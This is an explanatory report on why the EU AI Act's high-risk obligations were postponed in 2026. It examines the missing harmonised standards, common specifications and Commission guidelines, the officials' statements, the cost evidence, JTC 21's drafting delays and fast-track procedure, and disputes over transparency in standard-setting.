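# The Missing Standards and Guidelines Behind the Delay of the EU AI Act's High-Risk Rules

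## What must high-risk AI systems do under the AI Act, and what are the support tools for?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a small number of practices, sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the high-risk duties because the technical standards and guidance meant to help companies comply were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU, approved a changed version, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in June 2026. It became law in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Whether the missing documents justified a delay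 depends on what the duties are and what the documents would have added to them.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The official wording is on the *Article 6* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

One route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the regulation on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if an outside body must check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements (a conformity assessment). Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system must meet both conditions. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans would be a typical example. For some Annex I products, including aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment,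 machinery, the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the EU is to write matching requirements into the laws for those sectors.

The other high-risk systems are those with uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, policing, migration and the courts. People also call these systems "stand-alone" because the list applies whether or not they are part of a physical product. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification if its system does only minor or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but never if the system profiles people.

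### The duties

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has a shorter list. A table in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German network regulator, summarises the requirements. In a line each, the provider must:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life (Article 9);
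- train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10);
- draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11);
- build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12);
- give deployers the information they need to use it properly (Article 13);
- design it so that people can oversee it in use (Article 14);
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15);
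- keep a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors its systems (Article 17);
- put the system through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market (Article 43).

For nearly all Annex III systems, the provider carries out this last check itself. An outside tester, which EU law calls a notified body, is involved only for some biometric systems. Annex I systems follow the procedure that the relevant product law already requires, with the AI requirements added.

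### Why the duties need translating

These articles give engineers few precise instructions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all countermeasures, "is judged to be acceptable", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 9* page. That sentence doesn't specify who judges this or on what scale. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, but these too need only be "appropriate" to the system's purpose.

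The wording of Article 15 is open because it applies both to a program that reads scans and to one that scores loan applicants, and no single error rate would make sense for both. The lawmakers borrowed their method from European product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes. The law sets the goals, and standards bodies work out the technical detail.

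Finck (2025) finds legal shortcomings in the AI Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and offers the analysis as material for standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks. Finck takes "robustness" to mean resilience against disruptions of performance. If the analysis is right, the people writing the standard for Article 15 have to settle what the term covers and then find ways to measure it before they can set any numbers.

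### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal order that lists subjects and sets a deadline. It sent the request for AI to CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Both accepted, according to a later Commission request. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards lists ten subjects, which closely follow the duties: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

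JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and can raise problems early, but they do not draft. The committee prefers to build on international standards, but has to write its own where these do not fit the Act. For instance, the Commission ordered a new standard for the quality management system in Article 17 because ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has different aims and definitions.

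A finished draft then goes to enquiry, where national standards bodies collect public comments and vote. The committee works through the comments, and the draft normally goes to a second and final ballot, called the formal vote. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

Anyone can use a published standard, but it has no special legal effect yet. The Commission must first assess whether it accurately reflects the Act. For some other laws, the Commission hires outside consultants to check drafts, but it decided to assess the AI Act standards itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a step known as citation. An annex to the standard then shows which clause covers which requirement of the Act.

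### What citation changes

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof to the authorities, who can still overturn the presumption by proving that the system does not conform.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* also limits the presumption to the requirements a standard covers, so a company that follows a cited standard on logging gains no presumption for its human oversight. The article's central sentence applies the presumption to Articles 8 to 15, which do not include the quality management rules in Article 17. A draft of the European Commission's standardisation request likewise tied it to Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to order further standards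 to help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together, and its wording on those standards does cover the part of the Act that contains Article 17.

Following a standard is voluntary. A provider may meet Article 15 by its own method and defend that method if an authority asks. Once Articles 9 to 17 apply, they bind every provider of a high-risk system, whether or not CEN and CENELEC have finished any standards.

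Besides creating uncertainty, late standards deprive some companies, though not most Annex III providers, of a cheaper assessment procedure. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, explains that a provider of biometric systems may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Similarly, some of the product laws in Annex I let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

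### Three tools, two questions

Harmonised standards are one of three support tools. Common specifications are a substitute for them, which the Commission may adopt itself under certain conditions, for example when the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is expected soon. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, these technical rules carry the same presumption as a cited standard. Unlike with a cited standard, though, a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has to repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

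The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets the law. Article 6 required it to publish guidelines on the high-risk class by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Even final guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. However, member states must take Commission guidelines into account when they enforce the Act's penalties.

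| Tool | Who writes it | Legal force | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation | How can a provider comply? |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution | How can a provider comply? |
| Guidelines on Article 6 | The Commission, after consulting a board of member states | Non-binding; no presumption | Is the system high-risk? |

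The division is not strict. Article 96 also provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and these would help with compliance too, although no guideline can shift the burden of proof.

### An example: software that screens CVs

For example, a small company might sell employers software that reads job applications, scores every applicant and proposes a shortlist. The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and scoring people from their personal data is profiling, so the exemption for minor tasks does not apply. The company hardly needs guidelines to determine that its product is high-risk.

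A firm selling a tool that only converts CVs into a uniform layout could argue that this is a narrow procedural task, record its reasons and register the tool as exempt. If the tool also flags applications with missing qualifications, it is less clear whether it is exempt. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, part of its draft guidance, starts with whether the product is an AI system and what purpose the provider has specified for it. With worked examples from recruitment, the firm would not have to guess, and it might avoid building a compliance programme it does not need.

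The screening company, meanwhile, can do a lot alone. It can list ways its software might harm applicants, such as marking down people with gaps in their careers. It can set its test metrics in advance, compare results for men and women, keep logs, write instructions for employers and give recruiters a simple way to overrule a score. As a small firm, it may set up parts of its quality management system in simplified form. It can also do the conformity assessment itself, since the internal procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* involves no notified body. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) goes through the assessment step by step, but as a think tank's guide it has no legal force.

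The company cannot find out alone whether it has done enough. Suppose the software agrees with experienced recruiters in 88 of 100 test cases and shortlists women slightly less often than equally qualified men. The company has to decide whether 88 is "appropriate" and whether the remaining gap is an "acceptable" residual risk, write down why, and hope that the authority in each country where it sells will agree.

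A cited standard would give the company a test procedure, specifying for instance which error rates to measure, what kind of test data to use, and what to record. It might well set no passing threshold, because the right one depends on the use. An authority that disliked the result would still have to show that the system fell short. Without the standard, the company would have to defend both its method and its result. A common specification would do the same, except that the company would have to justify using its own tests instead. In either case, the company would still be responsible for the testing, and it could begin before any of these tools existed.

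### The original dates

To allow time for all this, lawmakers set a transition of two or three years before the high-risk provisions would apply, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. The provisions were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, which KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives as the Act's general application date, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The guidelines on Article 6 were due six months before the earlier date, so that providers would know by then whether the duties applied to them. Neither date depended on standards being ready. The 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

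## What did Henna Virkkunen say was missing, and when?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" were missing. She was speaking to reporters in Brussels on 19 November 2025, the day the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI. She said postponing the high-risk rules would ensure that all three were ready before the rules took effect.

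The wording comes from *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, an undated report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT. Other websites reposted it, and copies stored in 2026 make the remark look months later than it was, but TRT dates the remark to the Wednesday when the Commission unveiled the package.

TRT says the AI Act was approved "earlier this year", although lawmakers adopted it in 2024, and describes a sixteen-month delay as nearly a year. Its quotation from Virkkunen is therefore a press report of what she said, not a transcript, but other accounts from the same day support the substance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported that she told the press conference the standards were behind schedule. Companies would have six months to comply once the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, and the extension would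 end in December 2027 at the latest. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), a news article published that day, gives the same reason for the delay.

### How her position moved

In spring 2025, the Commission did not yet treat the standards as a condition for applying the rules. In April, Euronews (2025) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that standards "are not mandatory", though they would make compliance much easier.

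Virkkunen went further on 6 June 2025, when the EU's digital ministers met in Luxembourg. Poland had asked for a freeze on the Act's deadlines until the implementing rules were complete. Virkkunen said that if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...", as quoted in CADE Project's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025). In *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the governments were split, with Czechia proposing a two-year delay, Germany open to an extension, and Spain warning that simplification must not turn into deregulation.

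A month later the Commission sounded much firmer. According to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), Regnier told a press conference on 4 July that "there is no pause", no "stop the clock" and no grace period. Several member states and businesses were putting pressure on the Commission. That year the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year halt.

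The standards bodies then missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. In September, Commission director Yvo Volman nevertheless told the Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Taken literally, that left room to postpone part of the Act. On 23 September, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen also wanted to keep the original timetable, provided that the standards were ready in time and the national authorities were in place. The Commission was already considering whether to propose a halt in November or December.

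On 11 November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Virkkunen told Kroet that there were no standards yet, "and they need to be ready one year before the next phase" (*EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). The next phase was due in August 2026, so by her test the standards were needed by August 2025, which had already passed. Even if CEN and CENELEC had delivered on the last day allowed, they would have missed that date by a few weeks, and citation would have taken longer still. Virkkunen would not say whether the Commission planned a formal pause, but the proposal followed eight days later.

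Virkkunen's statements are easier to reconcile than the Commission's because her condition stayed much the same, though her emphasis shifted. In June she said that parts of the Act might have to wait if the tools were late. In September she said that the dates should stand if the tools were on time, and in November she said that the tools were late. Regnier, speaking for the Commission in July, had attached no condition, and the proposal contradicted what he said.

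### What the Commission said in 2026

On 26 January 2026, Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, spoke to the Parliament's civil liberties committee. *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, by Andrews, quotes her as saying "These standards are not ready". She said the Commission had therefore given itself more time to work on "either guidelines or specification or standards", so that companies would have legal certainty.

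A week later the Commission missed its 2 February deadline for the guidelines on Article 6. Andrews calls the Commission's position a reversal in tone from the previous summer. When negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates in May 2026, the Commission repeated its reason for the delay, saying the new timetable would help ensure that standards and other support tools were in place before the rules applied.

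### The argument in steps

Taken together, Virkkunen's statements and the Commission's documents make this argument:

1. Providers of high-risk systems need standards, specifications or guidelines to know how to comply, and they need them well before the rules apply.
2. These tools would not be ready in time for 2 August 2026.
3. Without the tools, compliance would cost much more, and companies could not be sure that they had done enough.
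4. A postponement changes when the duties start but leaves the duties themselves as they are.
5. The rules should therefore wait for the tools, and waiting is not a retreat.

Virkkunen made the last point herself. "This is not about backing down from the rules", TRT quotes her as saying.

Of the three tools Virkkunen called missing, only the standards were overdue on the day she spoke. The guidelines on Article 6 were not due for almost eleven weeks, and common specifications, which are optional, had no due date.

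The Commission's formal reasons differ slightly from Virkkunen's list of three tools. In recital 2 of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission blames late standards and late national authorities for a heavier burden than expected. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the Act, and many missed the deadline. Two days after the press conference, the Commission gave national delegations the same two reasons in its slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025). Virkkunen had mentioned the authorities in September, but she did not include them in her phrase about the three tools.

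The proposal mostly describes guidelines as work in progress. Its explanatory memorandum, the Commission's introduction to the draft law, lists twelve kinds of guidance in preparation, starting with guidelines on the high-risk classification. Others cover the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Common specifications appear only as one example of a tool that could allow the rules to start.

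It was also unclear how many of the tools would be enough. Virkkunen listed the three tools with "and", while Nikolay used "or". Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when the available support was sufficient. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says*, reported that a Commission official said on 20 November, one day after the proposal, that there was "no plan B" for complying with the high-risk requirements other than technical standards. If that was right, the other two tools could not really replace standards, and the draft law offered less choice than it appeared to.

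### What companies told the Commission

The Commission consulted widely, though mostly on its whole package of digital reforms. Three consultations in spring 2025, on AI, cybersecurity and data, drew 718 responses. A call for evidence in the autumn drew 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms drew 106. The Commission also surveyed members of the AI Pact, a group of companies that have promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 responses. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis published with the proposal, gives these results on the AI Act:

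| Who answered | Missing tools | Unclear scope or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing AI (spring consultation) | 62 replies: no standards, guidance or other tools | 52 replies: unsure which rules apply |
| Organisations using AI (spring consultation) | 69 replies: the same complaint | 57 replies: the same complaint |
| Small and medium-sized firms (panel) | 18%: access to standards, guidance or other tools | 30%: unsure about scope and applicable rules |
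| AI Pact members (survey) | 52.5%: delays in standardisation | 75%: ambiguous requirements and lack of guidance |

These answers are good evidence that companies found the missing tools a problem. They are weaker evidence about standards specifically, because most of the questions combined standards and guidance. In the AI Pact survey, where the two can be distinguished, more companies complained about unclear rules and missing guidance than about late standards. The small firms' main worry was whether and how the Act covered them, which is largely a matter for guidelines. The Commission noted that stakeholders had repeatedly asked for clarity about the rules more than for changes to them.

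The Commission wrote that 77.5% of companies developing AI had named the timetable, given how late the tools were, as their main challenge. That percentage matches the 62 replies in the table if 80 companies answered, and those replies were about the lack of tools. A company that gave this answer might have wanted the rules delayed, or it might only have wanted the standards sooner.

In the call for evidence, most businesses named the missing standards and guidance, along with unready national authorities, as their main difficulty. Consumer associations, other NGOs, and some citizens and standardisation bodies disagreed with them on timing, arguing that the work should not slow down because companies might then stop investing in compliance.

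### What the delay was supposed to save

The Commission acknowledged that it had no reliable figures for the cost of complying with the Act, since most of the rules did not apply yet. It went back to its 2021 impact assessment, which put the maximum cost of the high-risk duties for all providers together at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards were available.

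To estimate the cost without standards, the Commission asked the AI Pact members. A fifth of those who answered expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 26.67% a rise of 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. From this the Commission derived an average increase of 34%, and applied it to the 2021 totals:

- low estimate: 0.34 × (€100 million + €100 million) = €68 million a year;
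- high estimate: 0.34 × (€500 million + €100 million) = €204 million a year.

The staff working document does not show how the Commission reached 34%. The average comes to exactly that number if one counts the top group as 80%, the other two at their midpoints of 65% and 35%, and everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among only the companies that gave a figure, the average would be about 57%.

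The sample is a bigger problem. The survey had 44 responses, and the percentages work out to whole companies only if 15 or 30 answered this question. That means nine or eighteen companies put a number on the extra cost, and they were estimating what they would spend under rules that did not yet apply. Nearly half of all respondents had more than 750 employees. The direction of the estimate is plausible, but the amount is little more than a guess.

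The sum is fairly modest for a single firm. The 2021 study put the maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if verification was needed. A 34% increase would add about €3,400 to €6,000.

The Commission said its AI proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million in total, but the postponement accounts for less than half of that, even at the high end. The largest item in the low estimate, €222.75 million a year, comes from dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which is unrelated to the late standards.

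The proposal had no full impact assessment. The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. That is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could at least have compared a fixed delay with a conditional one, or either with keeping the date and publishing guidelines sooner.

### Delay and retreat

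Virkkunen's claim that the delay was no retreat is true of the content of the rules, since the requirements for high-risk systems stayed the same, but not of the protection people would have had in the meantime. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. In the staff working document, however, it acknowledged that the new timetable could delay the benefits for those rights. It weighed this against the risk that, without a postponement, the rules would be unworkable or extremely costly and so restrict the freedom to conduct a business, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". Its only figures to support "extremely costly" came from the AI Pact survey.

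## Why were the harmonised standards late?

When Virkkunen spoke in November 2025, CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines for the harmonised standards, as the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows. The Commission first requested the standards on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. That standardisation request, decision C(2023)3215 (filed by the standards bodies as M/593), set a deadline of April 2025. A revised request in June 2025, C(2025)3871 or M/613, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026, which was after the first high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

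### Two deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months. Nearly 14 had passed when the final Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. That left a little over nine months to fit the drafts to the final text, submit them for enquiry, work through the comments and hold the formal vote.

In September 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC used their half-yearly report to tell the Commission of "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The Commission therefore knew about the problem fourteen months before it proposed to postpone the rules.

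Setting a new date took most of a year. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) dates from 14 January 2025, but the Commission adopted the final version only on 23 June. In January, a deadline at the end of August would have left more than seven months, but by the time of adoption it left 69 days. The decision also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the standards were due.

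Nobody could have met that deadline under the normal procedure. An enquiry alone can take twelve weeks. For example, the enquiry on a JTC 21 draft about the skills of AI ethicists ran from 18 September to 11 December 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group. In June 2025, none of the drafts that the Commission had ordered had reached enquiry. The first reached this stage that autumn.

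The decision, which Virkkunen signed, gives no reason for choosing August. The most likely reason is the Act's timetable. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, and she later said that the standards had to be ready a year before that.

Even the JTC 21 committee's own secretariat gave a different deadline. On 23 September 2025 it briefed the member states' governments with slides, circulated by the Council of the EU as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that put the new deadline in August 2026. That would have given the committee eleven more months, but the actual deadline had passed three weeks earlier. The slides also projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so the secretariat did not expect the full set before the rules began.

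### What slowed the drafting

The standards were officially late in August 2025 because the deadline was impossible, but that doesn't explain why most of them still had no draft ready for enquiry by then, more than two years after the first request. Participants give several reasons, some more convincing than others.

One explanation is that the law changed while the experts were writing. The European Commission replaced its 2023 request partly to match the Act as adopted. But the replacement left the scope of the standards, the list of deliverables and the technical content unchanged. The Act's final text had also been public for about fifteen months when the first requested draft went to enquiry. JTC 21 probably lost a good part of the first year to the changing text, and much less time after that.

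A better explanation for the later delay is that much of the content was new. On the blog adamleonsmith, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, argues that the EU asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Yet under the request, drafters must reflect the state of the art, defined as something "accepted as good practice in technology". The request also calls for standards that help reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and, where applicable, for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. Where no accepted practice exists, a committee has to develop one before it can write the standard. For example, in December 2025, two and a half years after the first request, JTC 21 had no complete working draft of its standard on how to measure and treat bias.

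Existing international standards could have saved some of this work, but JTC 21 could use only those that fitted the Act. The European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because "risk" has a different meaning in that standard than in the Act, so JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

This choice surely added work, but it is a poor explanation for the delay as a whole. EN 18286 was the first of the ordered standards to reach enquiry, ahead of the standard on logging. JTC 21 had left the logging standard to the international bodies, which tied the committee to their timetable, and the vote on it opened only on 18 November 2025.

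The need for consensus also slowed the work. According to Smith, few European standards committees have been as large or as varied as JTC 21, and its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The working group on risk management had to go through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" from experts who wanted points in the draft looked at again, according to the December 2025 issue of the ETUC newsletter. To save time, the group had already set aside a catalogue of risks that it had planned to write alongside the standard. The separate drafts also had to fit together, and in late 2025 a special forum in JTC 21 still expected gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies between them.

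In Copenhagen, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Two months earlier, the JTC 21 secretariat had told governments that the high level of interest had brought in many people who were new to writing standards. Both accounts can be true, since a group of 200 people may include few who can specify a test for the quality of a dataset. The state of the drafts suggests that such experts were scarce. In December the newsletter noted that the work on datasets needed more contributions, and JTC 21 had just relaunched the editorial team for the standard on conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who mostly do this work alongside their jobs, so neither body could simply assign more of them.

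JTC 21 also spent some of its effort on projects outside the Commission's request. One of these, a draft on AI ethicists, went to enquiry before any of the requested standards. Others covered the environmental impact of AI and ethics training. On 30 September 2025, the technical board that supervises the standards programme of CEN and CENELEC stopped the registration of new projects outside the request until the requested standards had gone through enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. The board acknowledged that some of these proposals met a real market demand, but its decision suggests that it thought they would take effort away from the requested standards.

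The Commission's checks also took time. In February 2025, two months before the drafts were due, about a dozen officials reviewed them all against the checklist the Commission uses before citing a standard. They found basic problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards related to each other, and their structure and scope. In the autumn, the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed to support a presumption of conformity. The drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, to be followed by another round of comments lasting until the end of January 2026.

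Not all of that time can fairly be counted as delay caused by the Commission, because a standard that fails the final assessment has to go back anyway. The Commission says this was common when it relied on outside consultants for its checks. The early reviews let some of the work happen sooner, but they would have helped more if the first full review had come before the last weeks of a two-year schedule.

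Late standards are normal in EU product law, and Smith gives several examples. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. The revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than ten years, and Smith writes that AI is probably a little harder to standardise. Given this record, the lawmakers who set the Act's dates had good reason to expect a delay, even if they could not have known its length.

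The timetable is the best-supported cause of the delay, because the dates alone show that the first deadline left only months for the final text and that the second was out of reach. The new subject matter and a shortage of people able to write about it best explain why the work then ran more than a year past both deadlines. The Commission shares the blame for the timetable. The shortage of people was harder for anyone to fix quickly, though CEN and CENELEC tried.

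### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. Normally the working group settles the text before the enquiry, and a formal vote follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out a different route for six of the most delayed drafts:

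1. A small drafting group, whose members are already active in JTC 21, finishes the text.
2. The working group receives it "for information and final comments".
3. The draft goes to public enquiry and a first vote, as usual.
4. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard without a formal vote.
5. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts preparing straight after publication.

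The ETUC newsletter lists the skipped vote as a separate measure and does not limit it to the six drafts. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These include some of the subjects where an accepted method was hardest to find.

The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The secretariat had already projected the first ones for the second half of that year, so the package was meant to prevent further delay. It would not make the standards available before August 2026.

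The last step carries the biggest risk. If a comment in the enquiry pointed out a mistake, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the mistake and correct it later. A company might build its testing around the first version and then have to change its tests. CMS warned clients to expect early revisions. The Commission would also have to decide whether to cite a text that its own readers had criticised. In November it reduced this second risk by promising to assess every ordered standard before the enquiry.

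The people leading the drafting of several AI standards objected at once. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that they had written to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the usual process. They said that giving the most delayed drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS reported that drafters inside the committee thought the streamlined process was likely to do serious harm.

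CEN and CENELEC answered the same day. They called the departure from consensus "exceptional" and said it was meant to deliver the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their own statement, they added that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They also said they had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in European standardisation.

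The dispute over the internal rules is hard to settle. A summary that CEN and CENELEC later sent to the European Ombudsman quotes a rule that a European standard goes through an enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote". But CMS describes the two bodies as relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure, and a general rule can have exceptions.

The objection about consensus is stronger. A working group that receives a text for information and final comments no longer decides what goes into it. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the open enquiry as a safeguard, but their plan allowed comments made there to wait for the next version. An expert who lost the argument in the small group might therefore be unable to change the first edition, except by persuading enough national bodies to vote against it.

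The package also posed a practical danger because JTC 21 was short of skilled people, and it angered some of those the committee depended on most. The committee's chair responded by working with the heads of the working groups and the project leaders on an implementation plan that took their concerns into account. The calendar JTC 21 presented in Copenhagen kept time for resolving comments, though with strict limits.

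A year later, the shortcut had achieved little. By 21 October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the ordered standards, EN 18286, and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. EN 18286 was not a result of the small drafting group's work, since the working group had already agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began.

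### Who writes the standards, and how openly?

A separate dispute concerned who took part in the standards meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, sent the European Commission questions in December 2024 while finishing a report on the AI standards. It complained that there were no public minutes or lists of participants for work that would become part of EU law. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, that transparency was a key principle for standards bodies and part of the code of conduct that participants hear about at the start of each meeting.

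That code is an odd thing to cite for openness, because it also prohibits participants from revealing without consent who else took part, or whom those people work for, when using information from outside the official minutes.

In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The group said that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

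The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, less than three weeks before CEN and CENELEC decided to hand six drafts to a small group. In her opening letter, she questioned the Commission about its role in monitoring the work and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

The European Commission's reply, signed by Virkkunen, cites a survey by the JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle whether industry dominates. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An "independent" might be a consultant with a large technology company as a client, a relationship the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. A head count is also weak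 evidence of who has the time to write the drafts.

Groups representing small firms, workers and consumers do take part in the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions' confederation runs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund their participation, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, although these cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

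The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that this would shut out companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a serious concern because expertise is already scarce, and such a rule could well have delayed the standards further. But the concern doesn't apply to publishing members' names and employers, which would not remove anyone from the committee. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards through their national members.

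In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission takes these rulings to apply only once a standard has been cited in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and it must refuse access to them if disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

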